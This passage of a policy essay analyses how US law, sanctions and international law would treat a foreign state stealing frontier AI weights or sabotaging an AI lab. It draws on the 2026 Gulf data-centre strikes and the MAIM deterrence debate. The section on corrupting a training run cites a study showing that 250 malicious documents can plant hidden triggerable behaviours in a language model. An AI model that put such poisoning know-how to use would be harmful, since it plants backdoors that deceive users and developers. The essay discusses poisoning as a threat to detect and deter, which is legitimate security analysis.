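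### The silent theft under each test

Prosecutors would have little trouble finding a charge, because breaking into a computer to take information is a crime in the United States whatever the information is. Weights also fit trade secret law better than a model's answers do, because the lab keeps the weights secret while selling the answers. The law requires the lab to have taken reasonable measures to protect its secret. A defence lawyer could quote Anthropic's admission about state hackers to argue that the lab's measures fell short, but reasonable measures need not be perfect. Economic espionage, the charge that failed against Ding, would be easier to prove against an intelligence officer, because the officer works for the foreign government.

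It is less clear whether the theft would meet the tests for sanctions. Executive Order 13694's clause on stolen business information requires a motive of commercial advantage or private gain, and nobody knows why the spies wanted this model. The Treasury could instead use the order's clause on unauthorised access if it found a significant threat to the country. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act requires no particular motive. Officials thought Ding's disorganised copying was serious enough to meet that Act's test, so they would find it hard to argue that the theft of a finished model was not.

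The silent theft would probably also count as a "significant cyber incident", although the theft of the turbine designs might not. Officials could cite one of their own orders as evidence that the stolen weights were likely to harm the whole country. In June 2026 the administration ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Anthropic thought the order was unwarranted. But if foreigners' use of a monitored service is a security problem, a foreign spy agency with its own unmonitored copy is a larger one.

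The United States would have a weak case under international law. The theft coerces nobody, so it is not an intervention, and it damages nothing, so it is not a use of force or an armed attack. France and the African Union would call the break-in a violation of sovereignty, but Britain and most of the Tallinn experts would not. A few of those experts thought that a severe enough theft could be unlawful, and stealing a frontier model might well qualify. The United States has no official position on the question, so it would have to adopt one before it could claim a right to take countermeasures, though it could still resort to retorsion.

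### Changing one fact at a time

**The thief uses the model for cyberattacks.** International law would judge each attack, such as shutting down a hospital, by its effects, whether people or the stolen model wrote the code. But the political reaction would be stronger because the lab's own product would be harming Americans.

People could disagree about how much the theft had added to the danger. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing in June that an AI tool had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours during testing. An official later confirmed to the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos had found flaws in such systems. But more than 100 security experts and executives wrote to the administration that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Chinese state groups already hack with open models, which anyone can download, so the stolen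 model would add to the danger only to the extent that it is better than those.

**The thief gives the model to its military.** This may be the outcome American commanders would fear most, but it fits the traditional American complaint about commercial theft worst. James Clapper called even the theft of fighter designs ordinary espionage. If the thief had no commercial motive, the Treasury would again have to rely on the size of the threat.

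**The thief gives the model to a company at home.** Washington has objected to this kind of theft since 2014. The sanctions clause would cover the thief, and the company too if it knew the weights were stolen. If the thief were Chinese, Beijing would have broken its 2015 promise. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) reported less optimism than in earlier years about Chinese restraint in this area, and said Beijing seemed to see hacking as one of many tools for acquiring American technology.

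Proving the theft would be difficult in a new way. The company could alter the model before releasing it, and investigators who noticed a resemblance to the American original would have to rule out distillation, which also makes one model resemble another. They would probably need evidence from inside the company.

**The thief publishes the weights.** Criminals and every other government could then run the model, and the lab would lose its trade secret. Officials would find it easiest to call this version a significant incident, and publicity would push them to respond, as it did after the Sony leaks. A state that wanted an advantage from the model would have good reason not to publish it, since its rivals could download it too. But a state with few computers of its own might publish it simply to hurt the American lab.

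| What the thief does with the model | Sanctions clause on stolen business information | Significant cyber incident? | Wrong under international law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | Motive unproved | Probably | Only on a broad view of sovereignty |
| Uses it for cyberattacks | Fails for the theft without a commercial motive; other clauses may cover the attacks | Yes, if the attacks cause serious harm | Depends on the effects of each attack |
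| Gives it to the military | Fails | Probably | Only on a broad view of sovereignty |
| Gives it to a domestic company | Passes, if officials find a threat to the country | Probably | Only on a broad view of sovereignty, though China would also break its 2015 promise |
| Publishes it | Fails, unless the aim was to help its own companies | Almost certainly | On a broad view of sovereignty, and arguably as intervention on the French view |

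### The argument for a national response

None of these tests makes the theft an armed attack. The argument for treating it as an attack on the nation is about what the government should do, and it has four premises:

1. A frontier model gives whoever holds it abilities that matter to national security.
2. Copying the weights hands over most of those abilities at once.
3. A private lab cannot protect its weights from a determined foreign state.
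4. When a foreign state takes something that the country's security depends on, and its private owner could not have protected it, the government should respond as if the state had taken it from the nation.

The first premise has become much easier to defend. On 2 December 2026, according to Faisal, the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. A state that stole the model behind such a discovery might be able to repeat the discovery. The main doubt is how long the advantage would last, since open models improve and a stolen model soon becomes outdated. But a thief who could read other countries' encrypted messages could do a lot of damage in a few months.

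The second premise distinguishes weights from most stolen designs. A manufacturer with the plans for a fighter jet needs years and a factory to build one, whereas a thief with the weights needs only suitable computers to run the model. The lab's restrictions would also not apply to the thief. Georgakopoulos (2026) argues in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic* that this makes protecting models more than a matter of industrial espionage. The premise is weaker for a state that has too few advanced chips to run many copies.

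The December reviews support the third premise, but they also suggest a reply. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs "could do a lot more" and that the government should require it. A company that could afford level 4 security but chose faster research has a weaker claim to national protection. The premise is sound at the highest levels, 4 and 5, where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that labs might be unable to protect their training methods without the government's help.

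The argument depends most on its fourth premise, which American practice does not clearly support. The F-35's designs mattered to national security and belonged to a contractor that failed to protect them, yet Washington treated their theft as spying. Someone could accept the first three premises and conclude merely that the government should guard the labs better.

### Objections and replies

States routinely spy on one another's most valuable technology, and the NSA would presumably want the weights of a leading Chinese model. If Washington called the theft of an American model's weights an attack, Beijing could say the same about American operations. A government can still punish spying without calling it illegal, as the United States did after SolarWinds, but this reasoning justifies sanctions, not force. A government that wanted to go further would have to tell its own spies to leave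 foreign labs alone.

Punishment also cannot bring the model back. The thief can make copies in minutes, and even if American hackers deleted one, they would never know whether they had found them all. This weakens the legal case for countermeasures, because countermeasures are meant to end a wrong, and the copying ended months ago. One reply is that punishment is meant to deter the next theft, since the lab will soon have a better model that the thief will also want. Washington can also make the stolen copy less useful by limiting the thief's access to advanced chips, as it began to do in November for other reasons.

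A state that expects to get away with stealing the weights has little reason to fear threats of retaliation. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, judge that the American government usually identifies who carried out a major cyber operation but finds it harder to prove this in public. They want a strategy that settles in advance how the government will act when the accused state denies responsibility. That would help only if the lab noticed the theft, and catching thefts that would otherwise go unnoticed requires better monitoring. Promising a severe response also makes a mistaken accusation more dangerous.

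The last objection is that retaliation could escalate. The thief's government might respond by attacking American companies or halting mineral exports, and a state that feared falling far behind in AI might see the theft as self-protection. Gekker and colleagues reply that silence has risks too, because if the United States declares nothing in advance and then reacts to a theft, it faces escalation without having discouraged the thief. This is a good argument for preparing but a less persuasive one for a severe response, and a president in the middle of trade talks might still prefer to do nothing.

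### A national deterrence strategy

The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems first in importance. In October 2024, a White House memorandum had already made protecting American AI from foreign spies a "top-tier intelligence priority." But the government has not said how it would respond to a state that stole a model, and no office is responsible for deciding.

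The strategy would have two parts. A detailed, largely classified document would guide the departments that have to choose a response. In a short public statement, the government would warn other governments that stealing weights or attacking AI infrastructure would have consequences, such as economic sanctions. It would not specify exactly which, so that a president could adapt the response to the case.

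Much of the preparation could start outside government. Researchers could work out how severely the government should respond to different acts, including stealing weights, sabotaging infrastructure, attacking suppliers and coercing employees. They could also check which responses existing law allows and study how rival governments would interpret a warning. Officials from the National Security Council, the intelligence agencies and the departments of State, Treasury, Commerce and Defense would then have to agree on the policy.

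The proposal is feasible because it needs no new technology, but a government that publicly names AI labs as strategic assets also tells foreign spies that the labs are valuable and perhaps poorly defended. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend careful wording. The bigger problem is credibility. Washington halted planned sanctions over Salt Typhoon to protect a trade truce, and a foreign intelligence service would reasonably give that decision more weight than a new public statement. If the United States issued the warning and then failed to respond to the first theft, it would be worse off than if it had said nothing.

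*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the labs' security as a national security responsibility and not as "a private business decision". On that view, a lab should not be free to stay at level 3 on the grounds that level 4 would slow its research. Rosen wants the government to help by giving the labs classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. A government that had set the lab's defences and shared its intelligence would find it harder to treat a successful theft as the company's own problem.

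### Should AI be critical infrastructure?

In August 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, called on the government to declare AI a critical infrastructure sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the new sector would cover frontier models and their weights, data centres and specialised chips. CISA would lead the sector's cybersecurity work.

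Terrence Kelly and Jessica Maksimov, who wrote the proposal, argue that so many industries now depend on a handful of models that one attack could spread across several sectors. Companies in the new sector could get threat intelligence, security software and help after an attack, often free.

Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, expects the government to cover frontier models eventually, but it might do so through the existing sectors for information technology and communications. The space and cloud computing industries have asked for their own designations too. Hayden also expects agencies to fight over which one would lead. The departments of Commerce and the Treasury already have prominent roles in AI policy under the Trump administration.

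The designation would change less than its name suggests if the theft were silent. Once CISA's reporting rule takes effect, a lab that was clearly inside a listed sector would probably have to report the theft within 72 hours. But the infrastructure clause of the sanctions order would not apply, because the lab's computers and services would still be working. Kelly and Maksimov's argument about attacks that spread from one sector to another also concerns disruption, so it is a better reason to protect labs from sabotage than from theft.

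## What if a state sabotaged an AI lab?

The silent theft failed so many legal and policy tests because stealing a model leaves the lab's own copy working. Sabotage does break something, and a government's response would probably depend on what broke and whether anyone could prove that a foreign state was responsible.

| What the attacker does | Likely legal category | Closest past case | Response that case predicts |
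|---|---|---|---|
| Quietly corrupts a training run | Violation of sovereignty, on a broad view | SolarWinds | None until someone discovers it, then perhaps sanctions |
| Deletes the lab's data and weights | Violation of sovereignty; use of force only on a broad view | Sony and Las Vegas Sands | Anything from a year of silence to sanctions within weeks |
| Uses code to wreck power or cooling equipment | Use of force, perhaps an armed attack | Stuxnet | No public claim of self-defence, then covert retaliation |
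| Hits a data centre with a missile or drone | Armed attack, if the damage is grave enough | The 2026 strikes in the Gulf | An appeal to the UN, and possibly force |

### A training run that goes wrong

Suppose a foreign intelligence service secretly alters some of the data or code that a lab uses to train its next model. Training finishes on time, but the model is worse at programming than the developers expected, and they spend months looking for the reason.

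This is the mildest of the four cases and the hardest to respond to, because the lab may never learn that anyone attacked it. Training runs also go badly for ordinary reasons, such as programming mistakes, faulty chips or poorly chosen data. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, argues that developers would probably notice crude interference, because they track a model's performance closely during training, and could go back to an earlier saved version. But the essay also notes that developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at a particular skill, such as finding software flaws. If they don't know how good the model should have been, they cannot easily tell that someone made it worse.

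To prove sabotage, engineers would have to find the altered files, rule out an employee's mistake, and perhaps repeat part of the training run without the changes. Intelligence agencies could start working out who was responsible only after that. A lab might also suspect sabotage too quickly, since investors would forgive a foreign attack more readily than a bad product.

The attacker may not need to change much. Mahmood's brief for the America First Policy Institute, *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (2026), cites a study in which 250 malicious documents were enough to corrupt a model with 13 billion parameters. The number needed did not grow with the size of the model. The study concerned hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger later, so it does not show that 250 documents could make a whole model worse. Mahmood expects China to try such attacks on American labs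 but does not cite a confirmed case.

If the lab found proof of the sabotage, the United States would have a better case for sanctions than over a silent theft. Executive Order 13694 covers compromising the integrity of information on a network, and that clause does not require a commercial motive. International law would help less, because the attack would probably not violate sovereignty in the view of most of the Tallinn experts, since the lab's computers would have kept working.

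The SolarWinds hack is the closest precedent for the response to such sabotage, because the intruders hid for months and the United States punished Russia without alleging any damage. But the United States at first only condemned China for the later Microsoft Exchange hack, so which country attacked might matter more than what happened to the lab's model.

### Deleting the weights

If the attacker erases the lab's training data, its saved models and the weights of the model that customers use, the service fails within minutes. Mahmood calls the deletion of saved training progress "a substantial escalation in the AI race".

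The size of the loss would depend on the lab's backups. A lab with an isolated copy of everything might be running again in days, but a lab without one would have to repeat its training runs. Mahmood quotes an estimate that these cost as much as $400 million each in 2024, and they cost more now. Backups also create a security problem, because every extra copy of the weights is another that could be stolen.

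Wiping the lab's computers would probably violate American sovereignty under the Tallinn test, because the computers would stop working. Whether it would also be a use of force depends on how the dispute about damage to data is settled. Few governments would call it an armed attack unless the model's failure cut off services the country depended on.

The United States responded very differently to the attacks on Sony and Las Vegas Sands. A lab could not hide the damage as Sands did, because its customers would notice at once, and the publicity would push the White House towards responding as it did to the Sony attack. A demand from the attackers that the lab abandon a project would also push it that way, because officials could then call the attack coercive as well as destructive.

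A deletion during a war would be harder to interpret. In 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran, a hacking group called Predatory Sparrow said it had "destroyed all data" at Iran's Bank Sepah, and Iranians posted videos of cash machines that did not work, according to Middle East Forum's *Israel’s Military Pressure Joined by Cyberattack on Iranian Regime Bank*. As with the attack on Stryker the following year, it would be hard to distinguish a separate response to the hack from the rest of the fighting.

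### Stuxnet and physical damage by code

In the third case, the attacker breaks into the systems that control a data centre's electricity or cooling and destroys equipment. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, is the best-known example of code causing physical damage. It got into the control systems of Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, until some broke. Meanwhile, it showed the operators normal readings, so they had reason to suspect faulty machines. Press reports attributed Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially acknowledged it.

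Stuxnet fits the usual definition of a use of force because it caused damage that a bomb could have caused. Some of the Tallinn experts thought it was also an armed attack, unless the attackers could justify it as self-defence against a future Iranian attack. Iran admitted that software had damaged some centrifuges but never publicly claimed a right to respond with force.

Iran probably responded in other ways, including by attacking American banks. On that precedent, a government whose AI lab was sabotaged would show restraint in public and then retaliate covertly, possibly against other private companies.

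The United States might be less restrained than Iran was. It takes an unusually broad view of self-defence and could claim a right to use force over a burned-out power system even if nobody died. Iran also had a secretive state programme to protect, whereas an AI company would have to explain to investors and millions of customers why its service had failed. If a worker died in the fire, the president would find it much harder to treat the attack as a matter for prosecutors.

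Sabotage would probably slow a lab down without stopping it. MIRI estimates that Stuxnet affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread over many sites with different equipment and owners, and operators who noticed the attack could switch off the power.

### The 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf

The fourth case has already happened, though to cloud computing companies and during a war. On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The strikes started fires and cut the power, and firefighting caused more damage. Another drone landed near a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* could not establish whether Iran had aimed at that site. People in the UAE lost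 access to banking and food delivery apps.

*Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls Iran's strikes on the Amazon sites the first documented deliberate attack on commercial data centres in a military operation. Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guard Corps had struck "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy forces. Just Security points out that an attacker must establish that role before striking, and that nobody has published evidence that any military was using the sites.

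The later strikes are less well documented:

- On 11 March a missile hit Bank Sepah in Tehran. The Jerusalem Post reported that the target was the bank's data centre, which was processing military salaries, while an Iranian military spokesman quoted by IranWire said it was a branch. He blamed Israel and the United States and said the strike gave Iran a "free hand" against economic targets, although Iran had already hit Amazon ten days earlier.
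- On 1 April Iranian missiles struck the headquarters of Batelco, a Bahraini telecommunications company that hosts Amazon equipment, according to Al Bawaba's *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle’s Dubai data center* (2026). The next day the Guard Corps also claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. It had just named 18 American companies as "legitimate military targets".
- On 21 July, after a ceasefire collapsed, the Guard Corps said it had destroyed Amazon's main data centre in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026), in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, could not verify this at the time.

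By August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the region, and satellite images showed extensive damage to the Amazon site in Bahrain, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). In September, Amazon said it could not restore that site or one of its three UAE zones (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026). Customers who had kept data only in that UAE zone lost it for good. Most of the others had restored their operations elsewhere from backups, according to an Amazon notice copied in StatusGator's *Amazon Web Services Region Availability*.

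The host states treated the strikes as part of an attack on their territory. Bahrain drafted a Security Council resolution for the six Gulf states and Jordan that condemned Iran's attacks as a breach of international law and deplored the targeting of civilian objects (Security Council Report's *S/RES/2817* (2026)). The Council adopted it on 11 March by 13 votes with two abstentions. The resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes, and Iran's ambassador called it a "blatant misuse" of the Council, according to The Times of Israel's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026). The Gulf governments did not have to decide whether harm to Amazon counted as harm to the nation, because hundreds of drones and missiles were also hitting other targets in their countries.

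The American response is harder to interpret. CNN describes an American attack on an Iranian data centre as a response to Iran's strikes. But when American forces bombed Iran for ten nights in July, the military said it was protecting commercial shipping. The United States was already at war, so its actions are weak evidence of how it would respond to a single strike on an AI company in peacetime.

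A missile that destroyed a data centre in Virginia would almost certainly be an armed attack on the United States, whoever owned the building. If the same company's data centre were in Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI is a partner in a very large data centre project, the armed attack would be on the UAE. Under the rule in *Nicaragua*, American forces could then defend the UAE only if it declared that it had been attacked and asked for help.

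In wartime, a company's data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes to military action, now or in planned future use, and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, according to Just Security. A contract with an army is not enough by itself, nor is having trained a model that soldiers later used elsewhere. The data centre probably does qualify if the army runs the model there. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building then becomes a target, while the International Committee of the Red Cross would still require the attacker to weigh the damage to civilian servers inside. American cloud companies often serve military and civilian customers from the same building, so they would be safer under the Red Cross's rule than under their own government's.

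### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists expect states to attack AI projects even without a war. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued that rival states would deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers avoid war because each could destroy the other. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument and answer its critics. It has five main premises:

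1. A state that alone controlled a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, could dominate every other state and might even neutralise their nuclear weapons.
2. Rivals could not trust that state's promises, or its ability to keep the AI under control.
3. The likeliest route to superintelligence is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human help. This would take months or years, so rivals could notice it and act.
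4. Rivals are able to disrupt such a project, because data centres are too big and hot to hide easily, labs have weak security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.
5. A state that expects sabotage will hesitate to race for superintelligence, and will have a reason to accept inspections instead.

The Gulf strikes support the fourth premise. An insurer told CNN that data centres are basically giant warehouses that nobody can do much to harden against bombs. But the strikes also support the most damaging criticism of the fifth premise, that sabotage only causes delay. Most of Amazon's customers moved their work elsewhere, and a lab could likewise move its weights. MIRI reports that in war games about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both projects continued, but more slowly.

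Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. It forces the rival to spend money on protection and steers it away from the riskiest research, and a rival that carries on regardless reveals its intentions. This is a more modest claim than saying the threat deters rivals. A government that believed it was months from permanent dominance would probably accept some delay and expense.

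Critics also doubt that rivals could detect what they were supposed to deter. AI already helps with research, and its share of the work could grow a little with each model, so there may be no obvious moment when a lab crosses the line. The analyst David Abecassis has argued that the last stage might take only days or weeks. MIRI adds that the proposal is circular, because states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but would need inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

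Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack on infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested where that line is. The comparison is weak because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a lab could hand its research to AI systems without any outward sign.

Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence depends on a clear trigger and near-certain retaliation, which AI sabotage lacks. Hendrycks and Khoja say this misunderstands the proposal. They argue that the threat works even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage, because the saboteur acts before the project succeeds. But they also want states to use mild sabotage to signal their growing alarm, and a lab that mistakes the sabotage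 for an ordinary failed run will miss the signal.

The RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) warns that poor intelligence might lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race for superintelligence creates this danger with or without their proposal. They are partly right, since states can sabotage one another without a theory to justify it. But a government that has publicly endorsed such attacks will find it harder to condemn one against its own labs.

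The proposal also conflicts with efforts to protect the labs. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher point out that labs would need enough security to keep out terrorists and criminals, but not enough to stop rival governments from watching and sabotaging them. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly advise states not to protect projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. An American lab that reached the highest level on RAND's security scale might therefore make this kind of deterrence less stable.

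### A private target and a silent government

MAIM is mainly a theory about governments, but the leading American AI projects belong to companies. A company cannot negotiate limits with Beijing, promise retaliation or admit Chinese inspectors on behalf of the United States. It may also keep going after a warning because a competitor will. MIRI suggests that governments could let private labs race ahead for fear that any interference would ruin the country's chance of winning.

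The United States has not said what it would do if a state sabotaged an AI lab, so a rival would have to guess from past cases. The rival could reasonably conclude that corrupting a training run or wiping a lab's computers would bring sanctions at worst, particularly if it were a large trading partner. That guess could be badly wrong, because officials who did little about earlier hacks might regard a leading AI model as far more important than a casino's servers.

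Washington's silence about attacks on its own AI labs also weakens its threats against foreign ones. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call for Washington to make clear its position on rivals' destabilising projects. If it announced that it might sabotage a Chinese lab but said nothing about attacks on American ones, China could treat the announcement as permission to do the same. If the warning covered both, American companies would at least know whether their government regarded their research as a national project, which would bring both protection and restrictions.

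### Could sabotage be self-defence?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that seeking total dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and that critics who call sabotage coercive are mistaking "self-defense for aggression". They expect international norms to change as governments understand the danger, but their argument is much weaker under present law.

Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Mary Ellen O'Connell, a law professor at Notre Dame, told the International Bar Association for *Airstrikes on Iran* that pre-emptive strikes are always illegal unless the Security Council authorises them. Many governments accept a narrow exception for an attack that is about to happen. The traditional test comes from the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces burned in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary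 of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

Training a model, however capable, would not count as an imminent attack, because building a weapon is different from being about to use it. A state could appeal to a looser test of imminence that most of the Tallinn experts accepted, which lets it act in the last window before it loses the ability to defend itself. If a finished superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear weapons, that window might close before training ended. But even the looser test requires the other side to have committed to an attack. A private lab that wants to sell software has made no such commitment, and its government may not have either.

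The state would also have to show necessity, meaning that nothing short of force would work. It could first try diplomacy, inspections, limits on chip exports or a complaint to the Security Council. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a recursion would take months or years. That supports the case for deterrence because rivals would have time to organise sabotage, but it weakens the case for self-defence because they would also have time to try the alternatives.

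A state that sabotaged a lab because it feared the lab might lose control of its AI could not claim self-defence, because an accident is not an armed attack. It could instead plead necessity, a separate legal excuse for averting a grave and imminent danger. That plea might excuse corrupting a training run if the state could prove the danger, but most lawyers think it cannot excuse a use of force such as bombing a data centre.

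Hendrycks and Khoja compare their proposal to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. After the 2025 strikes on that programme, experts quoted by the International Bar Association said there was "no evidence whatsoever" that Iran intended an imminent nuclear attack. Israel's defence minister still called the new attack in February 2026 pre-emptive, Middle East Eye reported. A state that bombed an AI lab would probably also call its attack pre-emptive, and would have even less evidence that an attack was coming.
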